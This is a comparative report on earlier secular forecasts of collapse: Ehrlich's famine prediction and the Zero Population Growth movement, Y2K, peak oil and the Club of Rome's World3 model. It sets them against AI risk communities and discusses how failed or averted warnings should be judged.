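# Population-bomb activism, Y2K preparation and peak oil: earlier secular forecasts of collapse compared with AI risk

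## What is being compared, and how a forecast can fail

Since the late 1960s, several secular movements have formed around predictions that modern society was about to break down. Their members based these predictions, which can be called technical doom forecasts, on data, models or engineering knowledge rather than revelation. One movement expected population growth to cause mass famine, another expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, and a third expected world oil production to decline. People now often compare all three with the communities that warn about artificial intelligence, sometimes to dismiss the warning about AI and sometimes to defend it.

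The population movement took shape in the United States in 1968, when the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich argued that the human population was outgrowing the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That year he and a few allies founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG), a membership group that was strong on college campuses and pressed for smaller families and easier access to contraception and abortion. Famine on the predicted scale did not occur. ZPG changed its name to Population Connection in 2002 and still exists.

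The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers had for decades saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read "00" as 1900. During the 1990s companies and governments paid to find and repair these faults before the deadline. Some people doubted that the repairs would be finished in time, and a number of them stored food, bought generators or moved to the country. When the date came, the failures were scattered and mostly minor.

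Peak oil is the moment of highest oil production, after which output falls. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, argued that a region's output rises and falls along a roughly bell-shaped curve, and put the American peak between about 1965 and 1970. American output did peak in 1970, and stayed below that level until shale drilling raised it above the old peak in the late 2010s. Around the turn of the century a few retired petroleum geologists made similar estimates for the whole world and put the peak only a few years away. Their readers built websites and drew up plans for towns without cheap fuel, and some expected industrial civilisation to end.

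The AI risk communities are overlapping groups of researchers, forum writers, funders and campaigners who think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. They worry most that people will build AI systems that are more capable than humans and have goals nobody intended, and then be unable to stop them. Members disagree widely about when AI will reach a given level of ability (their "timelines") and about how likely the worst outcome is. Nobody can yet judge whether their main forecast is right, because it has no single date and the technology is still advancing.

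### Claim, forecast and community

Arguments about these movements tend to conflate a technical claim, a forecast of social collapse and a group of people. The three are easiest to separate in the case of Y2K. The technical claim was that a program with two-digit years would misread the year 2000, which a programmer could check by setting a test machine's clock forward. The forecast was that electricity, banking and food deliveries would fail together and stay down for months. It also required estimates of how many faults would escape repair, how many of those would stop a machine instead of printing a wrong date, and how fast people could work around the damage. The group was the families who stored a year's grain in the basement, and an audit of computer code could not explain their reasons for joining it.

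Evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to the others. A geologist may be right about the date of an oil peak without knowing anything special about how a city copes with expensive petrol. A community may have gathered around a sound calculation or a bad one, whether its habits are odd or conventional. With AI, how trained systems behave is a technical question, and whether they would end human control is a further forecast that also depends on politics and institutions. Describing how the people who worry about AI live and talk does not answer either question.

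### Four outcomes

When a predicted disaster fails to arrive, at least four different things may have happened.

**The mechanism was wrong.** Iben Browning, a business consultant and self-styled climatologist, gave a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States, on 3 December 1990. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* says he based the forecast on lunar pull and tidal patterns. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *A Mix of Science and Astrology* recounts that the press spread the forecast even though the national panel that evaluates earthquake predictions had already reviewed it. Many schools in four states closed, according to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*, but no major earthquake occurred that day.

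However, a day without an earthquake is weak evidence against a forecast that gave one a 50% chance. A better reason to reject Browning's forecast, available beforehand, was that most scientists denied that anyone could positively associate tidal forces with earthquakes, as Education Week (1990) reported. The hazard was real even though the forecast was bad, since a series of very powerful earthquakes had shaken the same region in 1811 and 1812. The Arkansas education department therefore told its school districts that Browning's prediction was invalid but that schools near the fault should develop an earthquake-safety programme.

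**The mechanism was right, but the date or severity was wrong.** Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the Parkfield section of California's San Andreas fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap is about 22 years, which puts the next one near 1988. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), the seismologists Bakun and Lindh predicted in 1985, with 95% confidence, that it would come between 1985 and 1993. It came on 28 September 2004, about eleven years after the window closed.

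Even this example is disputed. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake was not only late but also different in character from the predicted one, and that it could be expected under a simple null hypothesis. One difference is that a magnitude 5 foreshock came 17 minutes before the earthquakes of 1934 and 1966, but the California Integrated Seismic Network lists no foreshock for 2004. Anyone who calls a forecast "right but early" therefore has to show that the late event resembles the predicted one closely enough to make chance a poor explanation. Without that requirement, any forecaster who waited long enough would count as right.

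**People averted the disaster by doing what the warners urged.** "Averted" here means that the disaster would have happened without their action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out ozone-destroying substances. The level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since dropped by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In the 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 values by around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world if current policies stay in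 place.

The ozone hole of 2025 was among the weakest in decades. At its worst it was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). A single good year is weaker evidence than the long-term trend, and WMO (2025) attributed the mild season of 2024 partly to natural swings in the atmosphere. Ozone is an unusually easy case to judge because the damage had begun before the remedy took hold, and scientists could measure both the chemicals and the hole.

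**Something the forecasters had not counted on averted the predicted collapse.** In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt told the American Forest Congress that the country risked a "timber famine", in a speech that Carolina Journal quotes. He had grounds for the fear, because loggers were cutting far more than grew back and the timber industry of the Great Lakes had collapsed within a few decades. But wood consumption per person then fell from over 500 board feet a year in 1905 to under 200 by 1970, according to the Forest History Society's *American Forests* (2016). Coal and oil replaced firewood, and steel and concrete replaced beams. Tractors also reduced the need to clear forest for farmland, which few foresters can have expected. In 1910 farmers used 27% of cropland to feed draft animals, and by 1950 the decline of those animals had freed the equivalent of seventy million acres.

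The people who gave the warnings still deserve part of the credit. Government fire control, which conservationists had campaigned for, cut the area burned each year by about 90% between the 1930s and 1960. Forest Service researchers also helped railways make wooden crossties last longer, and by 1960 the railways used a fifth of the wood they had used in 1900. Most real cases probably involve a similar mixture of causes, and the argument is then about how much each contributed.

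### Why a successful warning can look false

Suppose a town is warned that its dam may fail in the spring floods, makes expensive repairs, and stays dry. The town would also have stayed dry if the dam had been sound and the warning wrong, so a resident who looks only at the result can't tell whether the repairs were needed. Writers on disaster planning call this the preparedness paradox.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a resident thinks the dam is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound dam always holds through the spring, while a faulty one holds 10% of the time without repairs and 90% of the time with them. If the town makes no repairs and the dam holds, the resident should lower the probability of a fault from 50% to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55). If the town makes the repairs and the dam holds, the probability should fall only to about 47% (0.45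 divided by 0.95), so the outcome gives almost no information about whether the dam was faulty.

This doesn't help the engineer's case either. The probability still fell slightly, and anyone can claim that a warning prevented a disaster that didn't happen. To tell whether the warning prevented a disaster or was simply wrong, people need other evidence, such as what the repair crew found inside the dam or how similar dams fared in towns that did nothing. The dispute over whether Y2K was averted depends on evidence of that kind.

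In hindsight, people can wrongly label many warnings as false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that various writers had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They accepted only four as false positives: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Acid rain, which critics had called harmless to American forests, was one of the real risks. A federal research programme found damage in high-elevation spruce and fir forests and warned that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall.

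Four in 88 is not the rate at which alarms prove false, because the chapter counts a false positive only if regulators acted and later science gave high confidence of no harm. This excludes alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the false claim linking the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism, which did a lot of harm. The study is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily, but much weaker evidence about warnings in general.

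### When Prophecy Fails

Many readers will already have a theory of what believers do after a missed date, drawn from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer just before it. In the psychologists' account, when neither came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and members who had earlier shunned publicity began to seek it. The book argued more generally that deeply invested believers who support each other hold on to a refuted belief and try harder to convert others. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, about the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with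 events, became famous partly through this case.

Thomas Kelly, in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the story is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before December, through press releases, articles in flying-saucer magazines and long sessions with visiting teenagers. Afterwards it fell apart. Martin soon told a magazine editor that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defence of the prophecy. The observers also influenced the group. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and another observer pretended to receive messages from space.

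Kelly goes further and accuses the three psychologists of deliberate deception. In *When Criticism Fails*, Baggio and Amouroux (2026) reply that the papers do not establish intent. They point to several occasions when Riecken declined to deliver or interpret messages, and they suggest that a tired observer's lapse at four in the morning explains what happened on the decisive night about as well as a plan does. But they accept that Kelly may be right about the distortions, which is the part of the criticism that matters for other movements.

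Other cases do not support the 1956 claim either. Kelly lists later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which recruiting did not surge after a prophecy failed and in some cases fell. *When Rituals Fail* notes that many Millerites, who had expected the world to end in 1844, left the movement in disillusionment. Scholars of religion have still tended to hold that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that broke up, and that two of the five groups in one influential review of survivals had in fact broken up at once.

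Kelly's own case is ambiguous, though. Martin and her closest followers gave up the flood prediction but went on believing in messages from space. Whether that counts as persistence depends on whether "the belief" means the dated prediction or the world view behind it. The same ambiguity will come up with people who drop a date for famine or peak oil but still expect collapse. Also, none of the groups in these studies argued from production figures or computer code. This report therefore checks whether each secular movement doubled down after a missed date, without assuming that it did.

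### Points of comparison

This report compares four features of each movement. Recruitment is who joined and how, and in particular whether the technical claim persuaded them or the forecast suited views they already held. Internal culture is how members lived, what they gave up, and how they treated doubters in the group. Forecast revision is a change in the date, mechanism or severity of a prediction after new evidence or a missed date. Competent forecasters ought to revise, but evasive ones do too, so it helps to know whether the forecaster said beforehand what would count as being wrong. Fate is what became of the group after the crisis failed to arrive. It may dissolve or take up another cause, and sometimes the fear persists inside an institution. No true scarcity of timber ever came, for example, but *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service* relates that the possibility of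 one shaped the agency's timber management long afterwards. The historian David Clary blamed it for the agency's difficulty in adjusting when people pressed it to cut fewer trees.

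## The population forecast and the campus movement, 1968 to 1975

The fear that population would outgrow the food supply was old by 1968. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population multiplies while food production grows only by fixed amounts. Since 1954 a private American fund had handed out more than two million copies of a pamphlet called "The Population Bomb". Ehrlich (1968) reused that title for his book and added a date, predicting that mass famine would come in the 1970s and that no crash programme could now prevent it.

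### From doubling time to famine

Ehrlich started from compound growth. A population that grows at a constant rate r reaches e^(rt) times its original size after t years, so it doubles in ln 2 / r years, or about 0.693 / r. Growth of 1% a year doubles a population in about 70 years, and growth of 2% in about 35. Ehrlich left out the logarithm but gave these doubling times and compared them to money earning interest. By his reckoning, the human population had once taken a thousand years to double, then 200, then 80, and now took 37, which he corrected to 35 in a footnote.

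He blamed the acceleration on falling death rates. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, 22 of every thousand people died in 1945. The authorities began spraying DDT against malarial mosquitoes the next year, and by 1954 the death rate had fallen to ten per thousand. Birth rates in poor countries had stayed high, so many of their populations were doubling every 20 to 35 years. About 40% of their people were under 15, so a very large generation of future parents was already alive.

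A country whose population doubles in 25 years must double its food supply in that time just to stay as poor as it is. Ehrlich thought farmers in poor countries had stopped keeping pace with population growth around 1958. The world's population grew by some 70 million in 1966 with no matching increase in food, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year. Ehrlich quoted a specialist, Raymond Ewell, who did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, though Ewell thought it might manage by 1990 or 2000.

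Population growth had to stop eventually, either because births fell or because deaths rose. Ehrlich did not expect births to fall in time, because family planning programmes let parents have the number of children they wanted, and most wanted more than two. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and he thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. These dates make the forecast testable. The book also contains three scenarios of famine, plague and nuclear war, but Ehrlich called them possibilities, not predictions, so it is unfair to count them as failed forecasts.

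The food step was the weakest. Ehrlich relied heavily on 1965 and 1966, when drought ruined Indian harvests. He attributed the 5 or 6% recovery in food per person in 1967 largely to good weather, but did not treat the earlier shortage as equally temporary. He mentioned the new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice and said it was too early to judge them. That was reasonable in 1968, but he could not justify writing that there "will be famines" without being able to judge how much yields would rise.

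Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong, and in the last chapter he offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet. If the alarm proved false, he argued, people would still be better fed and better housed because of the effort to limit population growth. This argument works only if the effort does no harm, and Ehrlich was prepared to use compulsion where voluntary methods failed.

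### How far off the figures were

Later estimates put world population growth in the late 1960s at about 2.1% a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.021, or 33 years. At that rate, the population would have grown from roughly 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2001, or in 2003 using Ehrlich's corrected doubling time of 35 years. Growth slowed after the 1960s, so the population was about 6.2 billion in 2001 and passed 7 billion around 2011. The projection for 2001 was therefore about 13% too high, and it put the 7 billion mark about ten years too early.

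Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the predicted mass starvation "never came to pass". The count could still be disputed, because Ehrlich included children who died of disease after malnutrition had weakened them, and he estimated that such deaths already ran to millions a year. But he also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate, which instead fell from about 13 per thousand people in the late 1960s to about 11 by 1980.

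Population is easier to project than food supply because most of the next generation's parents have already been born. The food forecast depended on what plant breeders, farmers and governments would do within a few years. Ehrlich later said that the agricultural scientists he consulted had not foreseen how far crop yields would rise (Nater, 2026, *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich's legacy*).

Ehrlich called endless doubling of the population an "absurd assumption" and expected deaths to interrupt it, so he does not deserve credit for a good population forecast alongside a bad famine forecast. In a talk distributed in Oregon by a medical students' newsletter, The Pulse (1970), he thought it highly unlikely that Colombia's population would double from 20 million to 40 million by 1990, because the country could not support that many people. Colombia had about 33 million people in 1990. He was right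 that the population would not double, but it fell short because Colombians had smaller families. World population stayed fairly close to the trend, which is evidence against the famine forecast.

### Zero Population Growth

Richard Bowers, a Connecticut lawyer, suggested forming an organisation around the book's message. In 1968 he founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG) with Ehrlich and Charles Remington, an entomologist at Yale. They took the name from the sociologist Kingsley Davis, who had coined it the year before for a population in which births and deaths balance. Remington recalled, in a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Population Connection*, that they officially tied the group to the United States to avoid "gringoism", meaning North Americans telling other peoples what to do. Even so, by 1970 ZPG was aiming for zero growth in the United States by 1980 and in the world by 1990.

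ZPG's membership rose from a few hundred to more than 30,000 within about three years. *Malthus at the Movies* (Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, 2018) gives 35,000 members and more than 400 local and state chapters by 1971. Time's *Here's When Americans Really Started to Panic About Overpopulation* (2016), drawing on a Life magazine report of April 1970, gives just over 100 chapters. Both counts are probably right, since ZPG grew very fast in the year or so between them. Life was also writing about campuses, while the later figure includes state and town groups.

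Chapter members wrote letters, lobbied, handed out leaflets and put stickers on their cars with slogans such as "Stop Heir Pollution" and "Control Your Local Stork". Most of the young campaigners pledged to have no more than two children. The folk singer Pete Seeger wrote them a song, "We'll All Be A-Doubling". Students at Northwestern and Rutgers held hunger strikes and argued fiercely about vasectomies, and some activists ran contests to win a free vasectomy or a prescription for the pill. The group also opened vasectomy clinics and gave out condoms, according to *Zero Population Growth* (Snell, 2003).

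In 1972, the ZPG chapter at Southern Illinois University made a short film in which dots, each representing a million people, multiply across a map of the world (Population Connection, 2025). Teachers still use updated versions. Members also tried to change what Americans saw on television. Ellen Peck, who campaigned for the right to remain childless, rewrote a nappy commercial for the ZPG newsletter. In her version, a little girl introduced as president of her town's chapter asked viewers to stop at two children.

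Joining required little of a nineteen-year-old at first. The pledge was about children most students did not yet have, and nobody had to leave college or move house. A vasectomy was a far greater commitment, and probably only a minority of the men had one.

### Who joined, and why

Ehrlich's book was a quickly written 95-cent paperback that readers mostly ignored at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Then sales took off, and the publisher reprinted it every month between September 1969 and February 1970. Ehrlich first appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* in January 1970, so television increased sales that were already rising fast. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation, counts more than 20 appearances on the show and over two million copies sold.

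Earth Day, the national environmental teach-in of 22 April 1970, came at the height of this publicity. Life had put zero population growth on its cover five days earlier. Ehrlich offered students who had just learned about smog and pesticides a single cause for both, because he traced cars, factories, detergent and sewage to "too many people". The underground press was receptive too. In *Earth Read-Out* (1969), the reviewer for Fifth Estate, a radical Detroit paper, approved of his urgency.

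Universities supplied the movement's organisers and audience. Two of Zero Population Growth's three founders were biologists, and in a recruiting leaflet the group noted that many chapters were "in college communities" and offered Ehrlich's paperback by post for a dollar. Ehrlich told readers how to win over friends who were childless, conservative, Catholic or opposed to the Vietnam War. He urged professors of any subject to end their lectures with a "commercial" on population. Professional demographers mostly kept their distance from the movement, and Ehrlich, who studied butterflies, had no formal training in demography.

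Richard Heinberg, later a leading writer on peak oil, was one of the recruits. In Resilience's *Paul Ehrlich* (2026), he remembers seeing Ehrlich on Carson's programme as a teenager and then reading the book. He and his wife decided not to have children, and he made a career of environmental writing. He seems to have encountered the forecast before he adopted this way of life.

Others joined because of commitments they already had. In *Countdown to Zero*, the historian Fendley collected oral histories from former members and found varied personal reasons for joining. Her 2020 newspaper essay, *Eugenics is trending. That's a problem*, describes many activists as firm believers in sexual liberation and women's reproductive rights, which they saw as part of their environmental aims. It also describes members who fought legal battles alongside women seeking sterilisation. For such people, the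 famine forecast was one more reason to want contraception and legal abortion. Former members interviewed decades later may play down their fear of famine, since it was by then known to have been exaggerated, but the legal work is evidence of what members cared about at the time.

### Women's choices, race and abortion

Feminists and population activists wanted many of the same laws for different reasons. Feminists argued that a woman should decide how many children to have. Ehrlich, following Davis, objected to family planning because it left the number to parents, who might choose four. While American law still restricted abortion and some doctors refused to sterilise healthy women, the two groups could work together without resolving this disagreement. ZPG also softened the disagreement by advocating only voluntary limits.

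Race was a harder issue for the movement. Ehrlich opened his book with a frightening taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum, and critics wondered whose babies he thought were too many. But he also told readers to dismiss breeding for intelligence as a red herring, and he called claims about IQ and skin colour "absolute and utter nonsense". ZPG aimed its message at the white middle class, arguing that these Americans used far more than their share of resources.

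In 1973, while ZPG members were helping women to obtain sterilisations, a federally funded clinic in Alabama that did not belong to ZPG sterilised two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, without informed consent. Smith College's *Prevailing Control* describes the family's lawsuit, which brought to light thousands of sterilisations of women of colour. Suspicion of population programmes was also growing abroad. At the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest, Western experts who expected support for zero growth met strong resistance from newly independent nations and from feminists, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

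### Nixon and the Rockefeller Commission

On 18 July 1969 President Richard Nixon sent Congress a message calling population growth "one of the most serious challenges to human destiny" in the rest of the century. The message came mainly from an older and more cautious campaign by foundations and officials. The philanthropist John D. Rockefeller 3rd had already proposed a population commission to the Johnson White House. Time treats the message as a sign that Ehrlich had won attention, and he may have contributed to the mood, but ZPG was still small.

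Congress created the Commission on Population Growth and the American Future in 1970, with Rockefeller as chairman. Its members reported in March 1972 that they saw no substantial benefit to the country from further population growth. They recommended that Americans plan for a stable population, which was ZPG's central goal, and endorsed wider access to contraceptives for teenagers and to abortion. They argued mostly from the quality of American life and did not predict famine. That May, Nixon, who was running for re-election, publicly rejected the most contested proposals, those on abortion and on contraceptives for minors.

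### Why members left

By then American women were having far fewer children. The total fertility rate, roughly the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates, had peaked at about 3.7 in 1957. It was about 2.5 when ZPG began, fell below the replacement level of 2.1 in 1972 and reached about 1.7 in 1976. Ehrlich had expected the low US birth rate of the late 1960s to rise again as the large post-war generation reached its twenties. He was right that there would be more young women, but they had fewer children on average than he assumed.

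ZPG can't take much direct credit for this decline, more than half of which came before the group existed. If each of its 35,000 members had chosen to have one fewer child, the reduction would have equalled about 1% of one year's births. Its slogans may have reached many people who never joined, but the pill had also been available since 1960, and more women were taking jobs. Snell thinks the group "surely played a role", while Time's reporters concluded in 1972 that its share was unclear.

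The low birth rate took away much of ZPG's purpose in the eyes of the public, because "stop at two" was a weak rallying cry when Americans were already having fewer than two children on average. The population kept growing despite below-replacement fertility, because the post-war generation was so large that births still exceeded deaths by more than a million a year. ZPG missed its 1980 target.

A hostile account, TheBlaze's *The anti-human zero population growth movement is back and still spreading lies* (2018), attributes the decline partly to Ehrlich's "obvious unrealized predictions". But disappointment over a failed prophecy cannot be the main reason, because interest in ZPG was fading while the food forecast looked more plausible than it had for years. The period for which Ehrlich had predicted famine ran until the early 1980s, and in 1973 and 1974 grain prices soared and famine struck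 parts of Africa and Bangladesh. *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study of future collapse, had also drawn new attention to the subject in 1972. The TheBlaze article's other suggestion, that people tired of the movement's attacks on families and its constant criticism of the Vatican, is easier to believe.

A bad film added to ZPG's problems. *Z.P.G.*, released by Paramount in 1972, showed a world government that punished childbirth with death. ZPG's leaders first hoped to endorse it in return for changes and 5% of the earnings, then sued over the name and lost. Members asked cinemagoers in San Francisco what "zero population growth" meant. Of 106 people asked before the film, 79 chose "no more than two children". Of 79 asked afterwards, 23 chose that answer and 38 thought it meant no children at all. The survey was crude, but letters urging ZPG to change its name had already begun to reach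 the office, as Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis report.

Population activists were also finding it harder to keep allies. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, the growing anti-abortion movement condemned talk of reducing population. Immigration accounted for a rising share of American population growth, so anyone who wanted zero growth had to discuss immigrants as well as births, and white liberals who did so risked accusations of racism. *The Environmental Movement's Retreat from Advocating U.S. Population Stabilization (1970–1998)* (Beck and Kolankiewicz, 2000) describes a "virtual abandonment" of the goal by national environmental groups. Beck campaigns for lower immigration and regrets the change, but Hoff, who does not share that cause, also finds that these groups came to avoid the subject. Popular enthusiasm had faded by the late 1970s, though many of the former members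 in Fendley's oral histories kept working for a better future long after that.

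## The Club of Rome and its computer model of collapse, from 1968

In April 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, about thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and officials met in Rome to discuss long-term global threats at the invitation of Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who had worked for Fiat and Olivetti. According to the Club of Rome's *A seed planted for the planet* (2026), the meeting dissolved into technical and semantic disputes, but a few guests kept talking at Peccei's home and named themselves the Club of Rome. One of them was Alexander King, a British chemist who ran scientific affairs at the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries. In 1972 the Club sponsored *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to argue that continued growth would probably end in collapse within a century.

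### An invited network

Unlike ZPG, the Club chose its members and capped its membership at 100. By 1972 it had about 70 members of 25 nationalities, none of whom held public office. Peccei refused to register the Club or give it a headquarters because he did not want outside bodies to pressure it. Members made no pledges about their families and did not have to change how they lived.

They relied on their contacts instead. King had first written to Peccei after reading a speech that Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had circulated in Washington. Dzhermen Gvishiani, an influential Soviet science official, sought Peccei out after reading the same speech.

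The founders thought that poverty, pollution, population growth and other problems were interconnected, and that governments were wrong to treat them separately. They wanted a way to study them together. In the summer of 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to a Club meeting in Bern and offered to build a computer model. He had invented an early form of computer memory and then used ideas from control engineering to study companies and cities. He sketched a first model on the flight home. The Club of Rome (2026) says that the Volkswagen Foundation then gave $200,000 for a larger study. Dennis Meadows, a young assistant professor, led the team that built the resulting model, World3. The team included Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens.

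The Club prepared the launch carefully, with briefings at the OECD and the Smithsonian Institution between 1970 and 1971 and presentations of the findings at meetings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro in the summer of 1971. About forty people, mostly Club members, commented on a draft. The team presented the book at the Smithsonian in 1972, and it eventually sold about ten million copies in about thirty languages. The full equations were not published until 1974, so most early reviewers could not run the model themselves.

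The study reached senior politicians quickly. Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, read it before publication and urged the Commission's president to plan for lower material consumption. In 1974 the Austrian chancellor hosted a private meeting between Club members and several heads of government. Engineers in other countries took up similar methods. In China, Song Jian used related modelling to argue for strict limits on births. Working through senior politicians and technical experts was much closer to the approach of Rockefeller's population commission than to that of ZPG's student chapters.

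### How World3 works

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, such as people, farmland or factories, and flows that fill or drain them, such as births and deaths. The computer starts in 1900 and repeats one kind of calculation until 2100:

new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Brian Hayes translated the whole program into a modern computer language for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (*American Scientist*, 2012) and counted about 150 equations. Only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest link the sectors, for example by calculating how health services affect life expectancy. The model also needs more than 400 constants and table entries.

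Some of these links form feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods that can be used to build factories, so population and industry both grow exponentially. Other loops restrain growth. If population rises while everything else stays the same, there is less food for each person, and more people die.

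In the model, the restraining loops act late. If they acted at once, growth could slow smoothly as it neared a limit. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) illustrated the problem with a separate simulation of the pesticide DDT, which assumed that the world began cutting its use in 1970 and stopped completely in 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Population can likewise keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children each.

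In the "standard run", the team assumed that people would go on behaving as they had since 1900, and gave the world enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. About 95% of the original stock remains in 1970. Industry keeps growing, and miners turn to poorer ores, which take more machinery to extract. Eventually so much capital goes into getting resources that too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industry then shrinks, and farms lose the fertiliser, pesticides and fuel they depend on. Population responds with a lag, so it keeps rising for a while, then falls as people die from lack of food and health care. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, industrial output and food per person peak in 2015, and population peaks at 7 billion in 2030.

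The team then looked for changes that would prevent collapse in the model. When they doubled the resources, pollution ended growth instead. Recycling that cut resource use per unit of output to a quarter did not help, because pollution still rose. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, farmland ran short. They then doubled crop yields, but industry grew until pollution was again too high. Even with perfect birth control added to these changes, the modelled world still collapsed before 2100. It avoided collapse only in runs where people deliberately stopped the growth of both population and industrial capital.

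### Why larger reserves bought so little time

A short calculation elsewhere in the book makes the result easier to understand. Suppose known reserves would last s years at the present rate of use, but use grows at a rate r. If use starts at U a year, the total used after t years is U(e^(rt) − 1)/r. The reserves are gone when this equals sU, which gives

t = ln(1 + rs) / r

Meadows and colleagues calculated an exponential reserve index, the number of years known reserves would last if use kept growing at a constant rate. Known oil reserves in 1970 were 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at constant use. With use growing at 3.9% a year, the formula gives ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039, or about 20 years. Five times as much oil would last only about 50 years, because by then people would be using seven times as much each year.

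The same formula roughly accounts for the standard run. If resource use grew at 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use would last 60, until about 2030. Doubling the supply would add only 16 years. A one-off cut of three-quarters in resource use, followed by the same 4% growth, would add 33 years to the original 60.

Critics have often quoted the 20-year figure as a prediction that oil would run out around 1990. *The Limits to Growth* invited this reading by calling the index a "probable lifetime", but it said the figure depended on continued growth in use, and printed another beside it that assumed five times the known reserves. It also said that actual availability would depend on costs, new mining methods and substitutes. In its more detailed model of chromium, use rose and then fell along a bell-shaped curve, much like Hubbert's oil depletion curves.

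The arithmetic was correct, but known reserves and the growth rate of oil use both changed. By about 1991 the world had in fact used some 455 billion barrels, but known reserves were roughly twice as large as in 1970 because companies had found more oil and raised their estimates of how much they could extract. Oil use also grew much more slowly after the price rises of the 1970s. It roughly doubled in the fifty years after 1970, whereas growth of 3.9% a year would have multiplied it by about seven.

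### Scenario or prediction

Meadows and colleagues said repeatedly that their graphs were not predictions. They deliberately left off the vertical scales and kept the time scale vague. They were looking for general patterns, much as anyone who throws a ball into the air knows that it will rise and fall, but not how high it will go or where it will land. They also wrote that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, since people would behave differently in a collapse.

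*The Limits to Growth* nevertheless forecast that, without a major change in the system, population and industrial growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", most probably in a sudden, uncontrollable decline. This is a technical doom forecast with a condition and a very late deadline, about 2072. Hayes points out that Forrester also used such models to advise Congress, recommending less investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Giving advice with such painful consequences means relying on the model for more than a general pattern. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a review for the RAND Corporation, likewise concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

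Journalists mostly left out the conditions. Time magazine's January 1972 report opened with an imagined future of cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and silent assembly lines in Detroit. Many economists were contemptuous. A web history of the debate, also titled *The Limits to Growth*, records that Wilfred Beckerman of University College London called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". A New York Times review by economists summed up the model as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". The 1973 oil crisis made shortages look much more plausible to the public, though it was caused by an embargo and production cuts rather than a lack of oil underground.

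### Prices, substitutes and invention

*Models of doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973), from the University of Sussex, was the most thorough criticism; it examined the model sector by sector and reran it with different assumptions. In the original runs, technology improved in a single jump in 1975 and growth then used up the gain. The Sussex group let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Freeman titled his chapter "Malthus with a Computer" because he thought the pessimism came from the assumptions and the computer only worked out their consequences.

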